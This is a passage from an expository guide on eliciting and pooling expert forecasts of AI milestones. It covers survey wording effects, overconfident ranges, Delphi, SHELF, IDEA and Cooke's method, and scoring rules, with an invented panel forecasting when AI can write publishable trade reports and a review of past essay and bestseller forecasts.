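Random assignment shows that the two sets of questions produce different answers, but not which difference between the sets is responsible, because they differ in several ways at once. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, though they and the former AI Impacts employee discuss several possible explanations.

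One difference is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expected a catastrophe might therefore have given later dates for occupations. This explanation would require many respondents to have expected a very large disruption and noticed that one set of questions ruled it out, which seems unlikely.

Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the survey called the occupations milestone "full automation of labor", which sounds like a change in the economy. Even specialists can read it that way. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

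Respondents may also have understood "task" as something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes unwritten responsibilities and often physical work. The former employee's best guess is that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be.

The examples respondents considered first may have shaped their answers. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which included writing a high-school history essay and a bestselling novel, before answering the tasks question. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go and gave a date for that too. People who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The existing data allow a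 partial test, because if the examples affect answers, respondents who happened to receive harder tasks should also have given later dates for "every task".

The exact size of the gap is not very reliable. Respondents given fixed years gave probabilities for occupations only up to 50 years ahead, and their median answer for that year was 10%. Their curves beyond that point come entirely from the tail of the fitted distribution. The raw medians can be compared directly only at 10%, where the two formats are fairly close. Respondents given that probability had a median answer of 40 years, compared with 50 years for those given fixed years.

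ESPAI also asked a question that didn't require respondents to give a date. They estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 from the occupations question. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human-level performance in one research area is easier than reaching it in everything.

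For writing, the main practical risk is confusing a task with a job. "When could AI write a trade reporter's 1,500-word reports?" and "When could AI do a trade reporter's job?" sound similar, but the job also includes phoning sources, going to conferences and deciding what is worth a report. The sample milestone covers only the writing, and mentioning reporters' jobs shortly before it in a questionnaire could easily lead experts to give later dates.

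### Ranges that are too narrow

Wording also affects how wide a range forecasters give. Psychologists have studied this mostly with questions whose answers they can look up. The *hit rate* is the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges it should be about 80%, but it is usually much lower.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave the two ends separately, a low value that they gave the answer a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that they gave it a 10% chance of exceeding. A third version also asked for a middle estimate. The ranges contained the answer roughly 40% of the time when people gave a single range, a little under 60% when they gave the ends separately,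 and about two thirds of the time when they also gave a middle estimate.

If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that should contain 80% of answers but contain only 40% are about two fifths as wide as they should be. Soll and Klayman found that some of the shortfall came from people varying the width of their ranges haphazardly, but most came from ranges that were too narrow. They suggest that asking for the low and high ends separately probably helps because each question makes people search memory again, once for reasons the answer might be low and once for reasons it might be high.

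For the sample milestone, this favours asking for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates in three separate questions, and having experts think about each, rather than asking them to "give a range of years you are 80% sure of". ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format already asks the three questions separately.

*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) compared two ways of asking about a range. Some participants were given a probability and produced a range that they thought had that probability of containing the answer. Others were given a range chosen by the researchers and estimated the probability that it contained the answer. Overconfidence was large when participants produced the range and almost vanished when they evaluated one. The researchers then built a procedure in which a computer proposes a range, the participant estimates the probability that it contains the answer,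 and the computer widens or narrows the range until that estimate reaches the target probability.

Their explanation is statistical. Suppose someone remembers $n$ comparable cases and gives the lowest and highest as a range. If the remembered cases are a random sample, the range covers on average only

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

of all such cases. With four remembered cases, that is 60%, although the range contains everything the person can think of. If somebody else names the range beforehand, the share of remembered cases that fall inside it is correct on average. The person has the same memories in both situations but uses them to estimate something different.

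A fixed-years question resembles evaluation, because the questioner picks the date and the expert supplies a probability, while a fixed-probabilities question resembles production. ESPAI's medians for the tasks question don't show that fixed-years respondents gave more spread-out forecasts, as this resemblance might suggest, with an earlier 10% date and a later 90% date. In both formats, the wait for a 50% chance is four times the wait for a 10% chance, but the fixed-years forecast is later. Medians across people could hide a change in the width of individual forecasts, but these medians give no reason to assume that naming years fixes overconfidence about AI dates.

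Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, had people divide probability among bins that covered every possible answer. In one experiment, people forecast the temperature in a city a month ahead. Ordinary 90% ranges contained the actual temperature about 30% of the time, compared with nearly three quarters of the time for 90% ranges calculated from the bins. People who had used the bins also gave better ordinary ranges afterwards, presumably because the bins had made them consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

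An expert on AI writing could do the same with bins such as "before November 2028", "November 2028 to October 2032", "November 2032 to October 2044", "later" and "never". Adding up the probabilities in the bins then gives the 10% and 90% dates. But dates have no natural upper limit, so somebody has to choose where the bins end, and that choice can affect the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people drift towards giving every bin the same probability. A form with five bins before 2032 and one after would therefore tend to produce early forecasts.

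The effect probably has the same direction for milestones years away. Experts forecasting AI have to imagine obstacles and shortcuts that nobody has met yet, which gives them more ways to leave something out than people recalling a date in history. The size of the effect is much less certain. The experimenters could check dozens of answers per person within weeks, but the sample milestone will give only one outcome, perhaps after decades. AI experts may also all err in the same direction, and widening each expert's range won't necessarily correct that.

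A forecaster also cannot simply widen every range by the factor found in the laboratory. The invented expert's 10% and 90% dates for the sample milestone are 2 and 18 years away. If that range is only 40% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, the corrected dates are less than five months and about 94 years away. A range that wide implies that the expert knows almost nothing. It seems better to improve the questions before the expert answers than to make large corrections afterwards.

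### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of forecasting, has met larger wording effects than any in ESPAI. In a survey it published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the format was "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million. (The examples and the format changed together, so either could be responsible.)

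In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying experts on AI and reported the early results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, but people still have to rewrite its novels heavily. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

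The report first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. Expecting 23% of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of happening.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her average forecast of the share is

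$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

LEAP scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is 26%. With the same beliefs, she would answer 10% if she gave the share she considers most likely, and 20% if she misread the question as a request for a probability.

A reader also can't infer a panelist's own probability of rapid progress from an answer of 26%. Another panelist could give the same answer while putting that probability at zero, because he thinks 26% of the panel are too enthusiastic to change their minds.

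Critics raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had announced the results. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also changed the post, and a critic who writes as titotal played an important part in this. The corrected description matches the question, but it doesn't show which question respondents thought they were answering. At least one said he had misread the question.

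Researchers at the institute had a decent reason for asking about votes. In 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives the institute something definite to score. They also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and this was one question out of 18. Both points are fair, but the institute could have had a score and a probability by asking two questions:

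> At the end of 2030, we will ask LEAP panelists which of these three scenarios best matches the progress that has occurred.
>
> (a) For each scenario, what is the probability that it will in fact be the best match? Your answers should add up to 100%.
>
> (b) For each scenario, what is the probability that it will receive the most votes from the panel? Your answers should add up to 100%, and we will score them in 2030.

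Both answers reflect the expert's opinion about AI, but the answer to (b) also depends on what the expert thinks of the panel. If the two answers differ a lot, the institute can ask the expert why.

Even the answer to (a) would not be a forecast about novels. An expert who expects superb AI-written fiction but no new cancer cures might choose any of the three scenarios, and a scenario can be the "best match" even when some of its details are wrong. Anyone who wants a date for Pulitzer-worthy novels has to ask about them separately.

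### The sample milestone in both formats

A questionnaire for the sample milestone could begin with the full definition and then say:

> Give the date when a system first passes this test, whether or not any magazine uses it. Allow for the possibility that no system ever passes.
>
> **Dates.** When will the chance that a system has passed reach 10%? 50%? 90%? Write "never" for any level it won't reach.
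>
> **Probabilities.** What is the chance that a system will have passed by the end of October 2029? October 2036? October 2046? At any time?

A survey with hundreds of respondents can randomly assign half of them to each format. A magazine that consults four experts can't learn much from two groups of two, so it should ask every expert in both formats, with some other questions in between, and have half of them start with the format that asks for probabilities. Their first answers will influence their second, which probably makes the formats look more consistent than they are.

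Suppose the invented expert gives the usual dates, 2, 6 and 18 years from October 2026, but when asked for probabilities says 10% by 2029, 45% by 2036 and 70% by 2046. These answers contradict each other even without fitting a curve. The expert has given a 50% chance of arrival by October 2032 but only 45% by October 2036, and the chance that something has happened can't fall over time. For the same reason, 90% by 2044 contradicts 70% by 2046.

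A log-normal with a median of 11.4 years fits the three probabilities to within half a percentage point. (To keep the example simple, the curves leave out "never".)

| | By October 2029 | By October 2036 | By October 2046 | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert's dates | 21% | 72% | 92% | 6 years | 18 years |
| From the expert's probabilities | 10% | 45% | 70% | 11.4 years | 44 years |
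| Average of the two curves | 16% | 59% | 81% | 8 years | 31 years |

The forecaster should decide how to handle such conflicts before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is tempting to keep whichever format gives the preferred date. A reasonable rule is to show the expert the contradiction and ask what they assumed for each answer. The expert may have been thinking of a single publishable report when giving the dates, and of 95 publishable reports in 100 when giving the probabilities. In that case the dates are for the wrong milestone, and the expert should give new ones. If the expert finds no mistake but wants to revise, the forecaster uses the revised answers and keeps the originals on file.

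If the expert can't choose between the two curves, the forecaster averages their probabilities with equal weight, for lack of evidence about which format is more accurate. The forecaster still counts the expert as one person when pooling the panel, and reports both original curves next to the average.

The average can hide how much a decision depends on the wording. For the student considering a three-year course in trade journalism, the expert's probability that the milestone arrives before graduation is 21% in one format and 10% in the other. If the student would enrol at 10% but not at 21%, an average of 16% doesn't help much. The forecaster would do better to go back and ask the expert what would have to happen by October 2029 for a system to pass.

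## Procedures for questioning a panel of experts

An expert who gives contradictory dates can resolve them with the forecaster. With a panel, the forecaster also has to decide how much the experts should hear from each other before they answer. Without any discussion, one expert's misreading of the milestone enters the pooled forecast uncorrected, but if the experts talk freely, they may all move their answers towards those of the most senior or most confident member.

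### Delphi and SHELF

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 1950s, keeps the experts apart. A coordinator sends out the questions, collects answers with reasons, and returns an anonymous summary. The experts revise their answers after reading it, and the coordinator repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much. The panel's forecast is usually the median of the final answers.

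In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi outperformed a simple pool of separate answers in 12 comparisons, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in 5, worse in 1 and tied in 2. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results are weaker evidence about specialists forecasting their own field.

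The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) puts the experts in a room with a facilitator:

1. The experts learn to express uncertainty as probabilities and practise on a toy problem. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, describes an online course that they can take beforehand.
2. They declare their expertise, their evidence and any stake in the answer.
3. Each privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value, a median, and the quartiles (the 25% and 75% points).
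4. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers, shows everyone all the curves, and asks about the differences.
5. The group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after listening to the discussion. No expert has to give up a personal view.
6. The facilitator spells out what that distribution implies, and the group adjusts it if the implications look wrong.

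Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared the two methods using three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then as a group. On a logarithmic score, which is lower when a forecast puts more probability near the truth, SHELF scored 34.9, Cooke's weights 36.3, equal weights 37.3, and the individuals between 40.2 and 48.5. But the medians from Cooke's weights were closer to the truth than SHELF's. With three experts and ten questions, the only fairly clear result is that combining the experts' judgments worked better than relying on one expert. Few other studies compare group discussion with mathematical pooling, as Williams notes in a thesis on the same trial.

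SHELF's distributions were also narrower than those produced by mathematical pooling. The experts may have learned from each other, or the discussion may have made them overconfident. No procedure removes an error that the whole panel shares, and on two of the ten questions every expert and every method overestimated the answer.

Discussion does help when the combined forecast has two humps. In the medical trial, weighting the experts equally gave one quantity a high probability of being near 0.8 or near 1 but a low probability of being near 0.9, which made no medical sense. Combining the forecasts of experts A and B, whose median dates for the sample milestone were 2 and 20 years away, produces the same kind of curve. If they met, they might discover that they had different events in mind.

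### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol combines group discussion with private final estimates. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organiser recruits a diverse group of experts, who *investigate* the question separately and each submit a first estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names, *discuss* them with a facilitator, and privately submit a second *estimate*. The organiser *aggregates* the second estimates, usually with equal weights. The experts don't have to agree, and the whole process can run by email.

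For a numerical quantity, the organiser usually asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the true value. If the expert says 70%, the organiser widens the range to the standard 80% or 90% confidence. These questions are awkward for a milestone that might never arrive, because there may be no latest plausible date. The organiser can avoid this problem by asking for the dates by which the expert thinks the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, and allowing "never" as an answer.

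*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports the main field test, in which 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef were randomly divided into eight groups and forecast 14 events there, such as the extent of coral bleaching at the next survey. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that the groups' pooled forecasts were often more accurate and better calibrated than the median individual's, and that second-round answers were better than first-round ones. Some of the second-round improvement might have come simply from answering twice.

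Hemming and colleagues then reanalysed 13 of the questions, using answers from the 58 people who had finished both rounds. The typical group's 90% range contained the truth 77% of the time when they averaged the ends of people's ranges, and 85% of the time when they averaged probabilities. This again favours averaging probabilities, although doing so produced considerably wider ranges.

### Cooke's classical model

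Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser writes perhaps 10 to 15 test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for both the test questions and the real ones.

Those values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should land below the 5% value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above the 95% value 5% of the time. Cooke's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would do at least this badly by chance:

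$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln \frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test questions, $p_j$ is the expected share of answers in bin $j$, $s_j$ is the observed share, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose that on ten questions the correct answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across an expert's four bins, from lowest to highest. That gives $C = 0.68$. A second expert's ranges are too narrow, so the correct answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives $C = 0.002$.

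The other score, *information*, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. Even if the second expert's distributions were three times as informative, the first would get over 99% of the weight. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

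Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them exaggerates their advantage over equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies, and performance weights won in 32 when tested this way. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and evaluates them on the rest. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, and the results averaged over every way of choosing that 80%, performance weights won in 26 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001. The typical advantage in the combined score (accuracy times information) fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. In the worst case, a study called San Diego, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

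*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies. Their average statistical accuracy on unseen questions was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54), but they did better overall because their distributions were more informative. A magazine publisher who wants a usable range may accept that trade-off, but someone mainly worried about a surprisingly early date might not.

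Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, weighted the experts using the remaining questions, and scored the forecasts for the removed one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the tail that was removed. Removing a head lowers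 the pooled chance of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, this makes the probability the method assigns to the actual results nearly a hundred times too low. The example is too small to show how large the bias is in real studies, but it explains why the two kinds of test could disagree.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that ten test questions are too few to tell skill from luck. Williams and colleagues report their argument that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, answers that Bolger and Rowe ignored the extensive public data on how experts had performed. Cooke and colleagues later tested the luck explanation by shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If the differences between experts were luck, the shuffled panels should have varied as much as the real ones. The real differences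 were far too large to be luck, with significance levels of one in a million or smaller. This shows that some experts do better throughout a session, but not that they would also do better on a different subject or over a longer horizon.

Hemming and colleagues point out that the score would rate an expert as statistically inaccurate even if their median were exactly right on nine questions out of ten, because nearly all the true answers would land in one bin. The weights also often end up on one person. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best weighted forecast was the best expert's own.

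For the sample milestone, the hardest part is finding test questions. Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about the reef that monitoring data would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef heavily. An organiser could ask what share of AI-written reports a group of editors will accept in a trial next month, but nobody knows whether experts who answer such questions well are also good at predicting when AI will reach 95% reliability. Equal weights seem a sensible default for a small panel, with performance weights as a check, because Cooke is an author of most of the tests that favour performance weights, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

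Organisers should ask experts for ranges even if they want only a single best guess. Cooke found that, across 570 test questions, averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 46% larger than pooling their full distributions with equal weight and taking the median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

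### Whom to ask about writing

Machine-learning researchers know which weaknesses of current systems their colleagues are working on and which have resisted years of effort, but most have never commissioned a trade report. Working editors know how often they reject human drafts, what "light copy-editing" means on a deadline, and which errors would get them sued, but they may judge AI from a free chatbot they tried once. Trained forecasters, who often know less about either subject, are skilled at finding comparable cases, reading the resolution rule closely and keeping their probabilities consistent.

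Seniority is a poor basis for choosing experts within each group. In the reef study, some individuals beat their group's pooled forecast, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings didn't predict which ones. In the medical study, the specialist who claimed the most knowledge of the two diagnostic tests did worst on the test questions, though with only three people this is anecdotal. Hemming and colleagues suggest 5 to 12 participants, with diminishing returns beyond that.

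The best-known evidence on trained forecasters comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions for forecasting world events. Less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved their accuracy scores by roughly 6 to 11%. People who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone. The project also moved its top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters", who stayed ahead in later years. Colson and Cooke describe this selection as giving zero weight to the other 98%.

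Most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year, so its results are much better evidence about short-term forecasting than long-term forecasting. Nobody has a comparable record for AI milestones, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Using a mixed panel is therefore partly a hedge against relying on the wrong kind of expert. It also lets the editors and researchers correct each other's mistakes about publishing and AI.

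### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is $(r - o)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a panelist believes the sample milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by October 2029. If she reports $r$, she expects a score of

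$$0.3(1-r)^2 + 0.7r^2 = 0.21 + (r - 0.3)^2$$

The second term is zero only at $r = 0.3$, so any other answer makes her expected score worse. Reporting 30% gives 0.21, reporting 10% or 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 0% gives 0.30. With the absolute error $|r - o|$ in place of the square, her expected score would be $0.3 + 0.4r$, and her best answer would be 0%. That rule would give the panel an incentive to report every probability below one half as 0%.

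Paying panelists by a scoring rule gives them only a weak incentive to report their true probabilities, and delay weakens it further. Suppose the organiser pays each panelist $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. A panelist who believes 30% but reports 40% loses an expected $1. If the question resolves in ten years and she discounts future money at 7% a year, that loss is worth about 50 cents today. Someone who runs an AI start-up, or who has just told a newspaper that machines will never write well, has much more than that at stake in the answer. The panelist may also doubt that the organiser will still be around to pay.

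Companion questions that resolve soon let panelists receive part of their reward earlier. The organiser might ask for the probability that, by October 2027, a system passes an easier version of the test that requires 80 acceptable reports out of 100. The answers will help identify panelists who didn't read the definition or who call everything 95% certain. But someone who predicts next year very well by extending the current trend may have no idea whether the trend will last until 2036. Ten questions that all depend on the same model release also provide much less evidence than ten questions with independent outcomes.

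Another option is to score panelists against each other, for example on how well they predict the panel's median answer. The organiser can do this the same week, and it rewards panelists for thinking about what others know, but it also rewards conformity. A panelist who believes 15% but expects a median of 30% will expect to score best by answering 30%, even if she has evidence that nobody else has seen. Peer scoring can discourage careless answers, but the organiser can't use it to find out whether the whole panel is wrong. The safest approach is to ask panelists separately for their own probabilities and leave those answers out of the peer score.

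### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, so an organiser might add one to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on the same kinds of questions. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Extending the trend in a straight line suggested that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026. A team of professional forecasters also beat the leading bots in each of Metaculus's quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so neither result reliably shows how the best systems of October 2026 compare with people.

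An AI system can improve a panel's forecast without being more accurate than the panel, provided their errors aren't too strongly correlated. Suppose the AI system's errors are typically 20% larger than the panel's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a plain average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error 9% lower than the panel's alone. If the correlation is 0.9, it is 15% higher. When panelists consult the same chatbot before answering, the correlation rises, and adding that chatbot to the panel then mostly counts its forecast twice.

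Most questions in these contests also resolve within months. For a milestone years away, it seems best to have the AI system list comparable cases and look for gaps in the resolution rule, and to report the pooled forecast with and without the system's answer. Training may also have biased the system's view of when AI will replace paid writers, though the people who build it may be biased too.

### A panel session on the sample milestone

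In October 2026, a trade-magazine publisher brings together two machine-learning researchers, two editors and two trained forecasters. The session follows the IDEA protocol but starts with the training and declarations of interest used in SHELF. All the answers are invented.

A week before the questioning, the organiser sends the panelists the full definition of the milestone, the limit on copy-editing, and a few pages of evidence. The panelists practise on a question with a known answer and declare their interests. Researcher 1 owns shares in an AI company, which the organiser records without reducing the weight of the researcher's answers. Each panelist then answers privately in both question formats and works with the organiser to resolve any contradictions between the answers. The table gives the resulting 10%, 50% and 90% dates, in years from October 2026.

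| Panelist | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Researcher 2 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 6, 18 |
| Editor 1 | 5, 15, 45 | 4, 12, 36 |
| Editor 2 | 10, 20, 40 | 4, 10, 25 |
| Forecaster 1 | 2, 8, 32 | 2, 8, 32 |
| Forecaster 2 | 3, 9, 27 | 3, 9, 27 |

The organiser shows everyone the first-round answers without names and asks what would have to be true for the earliest and the latest to be right. Researcher 1 had assumed that a company could run the test many times and publish its best result. The definition requires the 100 commissions to be named in advance, so Researcher 1 doubles the time to all three dates. Editor 2 had assumed that the system must phone sources for quotes. The brief supplies the source material, so Editor 2 chooses much earlier dates. Editor 1 changes their forecast a little after hearing how systems can check a draft against its sources.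 The other three don't change their minds, and the organiser doesn't press them.

The organiser fits a log-normal curve to each panelist's dates and averages the probabilities with equal weights, again leaving out "never" for simplicity:

| | By October 2029 | By October 2036 | By October 2046 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 22% | 55% | 78% | 1.8 years | 8.7 years | 31 years |
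| Second round | 15% | 62% | 85% | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |

The discussion lowered the forecast probability of arrival within three years and raised the probability of arrival within ten. A publisher who looked only at the 50% date would see it move earlier and might wrongly conclude that the near-term risk had grown.

The range also narrowed. The two largest changes came from experts correcting their misreadings of the definition, so the organiser has good reason to prefer the second round. The narrowing would be worrying if people had moved only to be closer to the group. The organiser still keeps the first-round answers and the reason for each change, because the panel will need them when new evidence arrives.

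Two checks show how much the result depends on the organiser's choices. Taking the median of the six second-round answers at each probability gives 2.5, 8.5 and 26 years, close to the pooled dates. Leaving out Researcher 1 lowers the chance of arrival by October 2029 from 15% to 12%, and by October 2036 from 62% to 55%.

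## What experts predicted about AI writing and how it turned out

The invented panel gave the sample milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 7.5 years. Real experts' past predictions about AI writing help show how much such a forecast is worth. Since 2016, survey researchers have asked experts when AI will be able to write a history essay that earns high grades and a novel that becomes a New York Times bestseller. Ten years later, we can roughly judge the essay forecasts, but it is mostly still unclear how the bestseller forecasts turned out.

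### The dates for the essay and the bestseller

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first ESPAI round, sent in May and June 2016 to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Forty-two of them forecast when AI could write an essay for a high-school history class that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Another 27 forecast when AI could write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". The pooled forecasts reached 50% probability at 9.6 years for the essay (2026) and 33 years for the bestseller (2049).

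Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but changed the wording. They specified a ten-page essay for a college class, dropped the short story, and required the novel to actually reach the bestseller list. They also asked when each result would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible, as in the 2016 survey. Feasible there meant that a well-resourced laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to.

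Both surveys used fixed-probabilities questions for some respondents and fixed-years questions for others. These are the median raw answers, all counted from the date of the survey:

| Milestone | Wait for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability by a given year |
|---|---|---|
| School essay, 2016 | 2, 7 and 15 years (20 people) | 25% in 10 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 (22 people) |
| College essay, 2019 | 5, 10 and 15 years (17 people) | 5% in 1 year, 50% in 5, 85% in 10 (19 people) |
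| Bestseller, 2016 | 10, 30 and 50 years (15 people) | 1% in 10 years, 20% in 20, 62% in 50 (12 people) |
| Bestseller, 2019 | 5, 15 and 25 years (17 people) | about 0% in 1 year, 8% in 5, 20% in 10 (18 people) |

The groups are tiny. A headline such as "researchers expect an AI bestseller in 2049" rests on 27 people, split between two question formats.

### Why the 2016 bestseller has two dates

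Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 forecast for an AI-written bestseller as 2059, ten years later than the original paper. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and use the same 27 answers, but they pool those answers differently.

Both teams fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. Grace and colleagues then averaged the probabilities at each date. Zhang and colleagues took the median of everyone's shape parameters and, separately, the median of everyone's scale parameters, and drew a single curve from the two medians:

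$$F_{2049}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i G(t;\, a_i, \theta_i) \qquad\qquad F_{2059}(t) = G\big(t;\, \operatorname{med}(a_i), \operatorname{med}(\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the gamma curve, and $a_i$ and $\theta_i$ are respondent $i$'s shape and scale.

The second method has some support from earlier forecasting studies, and a few very large answers have little effect on it. But the median shape and median scale may come from different people, so the pooled curve can differ from every respondent's forecast. The average wait under a gamma curve is its shape times its scale. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 3 and 9 and scales of 30, 2 and 5, which gives average waits of 30, 6 and 45 years. The median shape is 3 and the median scale is 5, so the pooled curve has an average wait of 15 years, half that of the middle respondent.

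The first method probably gave an earlier date because a minority expected a bestseller soon. Among the 12 people who gave probabilities, the median chance of one by 2026 was 1%, but the average was 19%, because a quarter of them put the chance above 40% and averaging gives their answers full weight.

The 2016 estimate of 2059 is comparable with the 2019 estimate of 2034, because Zhang and colleagues pooled their data the same way. The 2049 estimate used a different method, so comparing it with 2034 would understate the change by ten years.

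### Did researchers really change their minds?

Taken at face value, the predicted date for an AI-written bestseller moved 25 years closer in a little over three years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this might reflect progress with transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They also point out that the 2019 wording was stricter, since it required a laboratory to produce the result and publish it, which makes the earlier date more striking.

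The shift is less solid than it looks. They tested each milestone separately and found a statistically significant change for only three: grouping unfamiliar images, the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates, and Atari games. Even those three passed only one of the two tests. The bestseller passed neither. They also went back to people who had answered in 2016, and 41 of them forecast the same milestones again. Those who gave dates gave slightly *longer* waits the second time. (Only one of them gave dates for the bestseller, and that person put the 50% date 70 years away.)

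In the raw answers, both groups at least came to expect the bestseller sooner. People who gave dates moved their 50% date from 2046 to 2034, and people who gave probabilities raised the chance of it happening within ten years from 1% to 20%.

Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the 50% date for the essay moved from 2023 to 2029 among people who gave dates, and from 2036 to 2024 among people who gave probabilities. The change to a longer college essay could explain the first shift but not the second. The years listed on the form may better explain the second, since they were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016 and 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. The respondents and the essay also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form, but it does make the shifts in the essay forecasts very weak evidence about AI.

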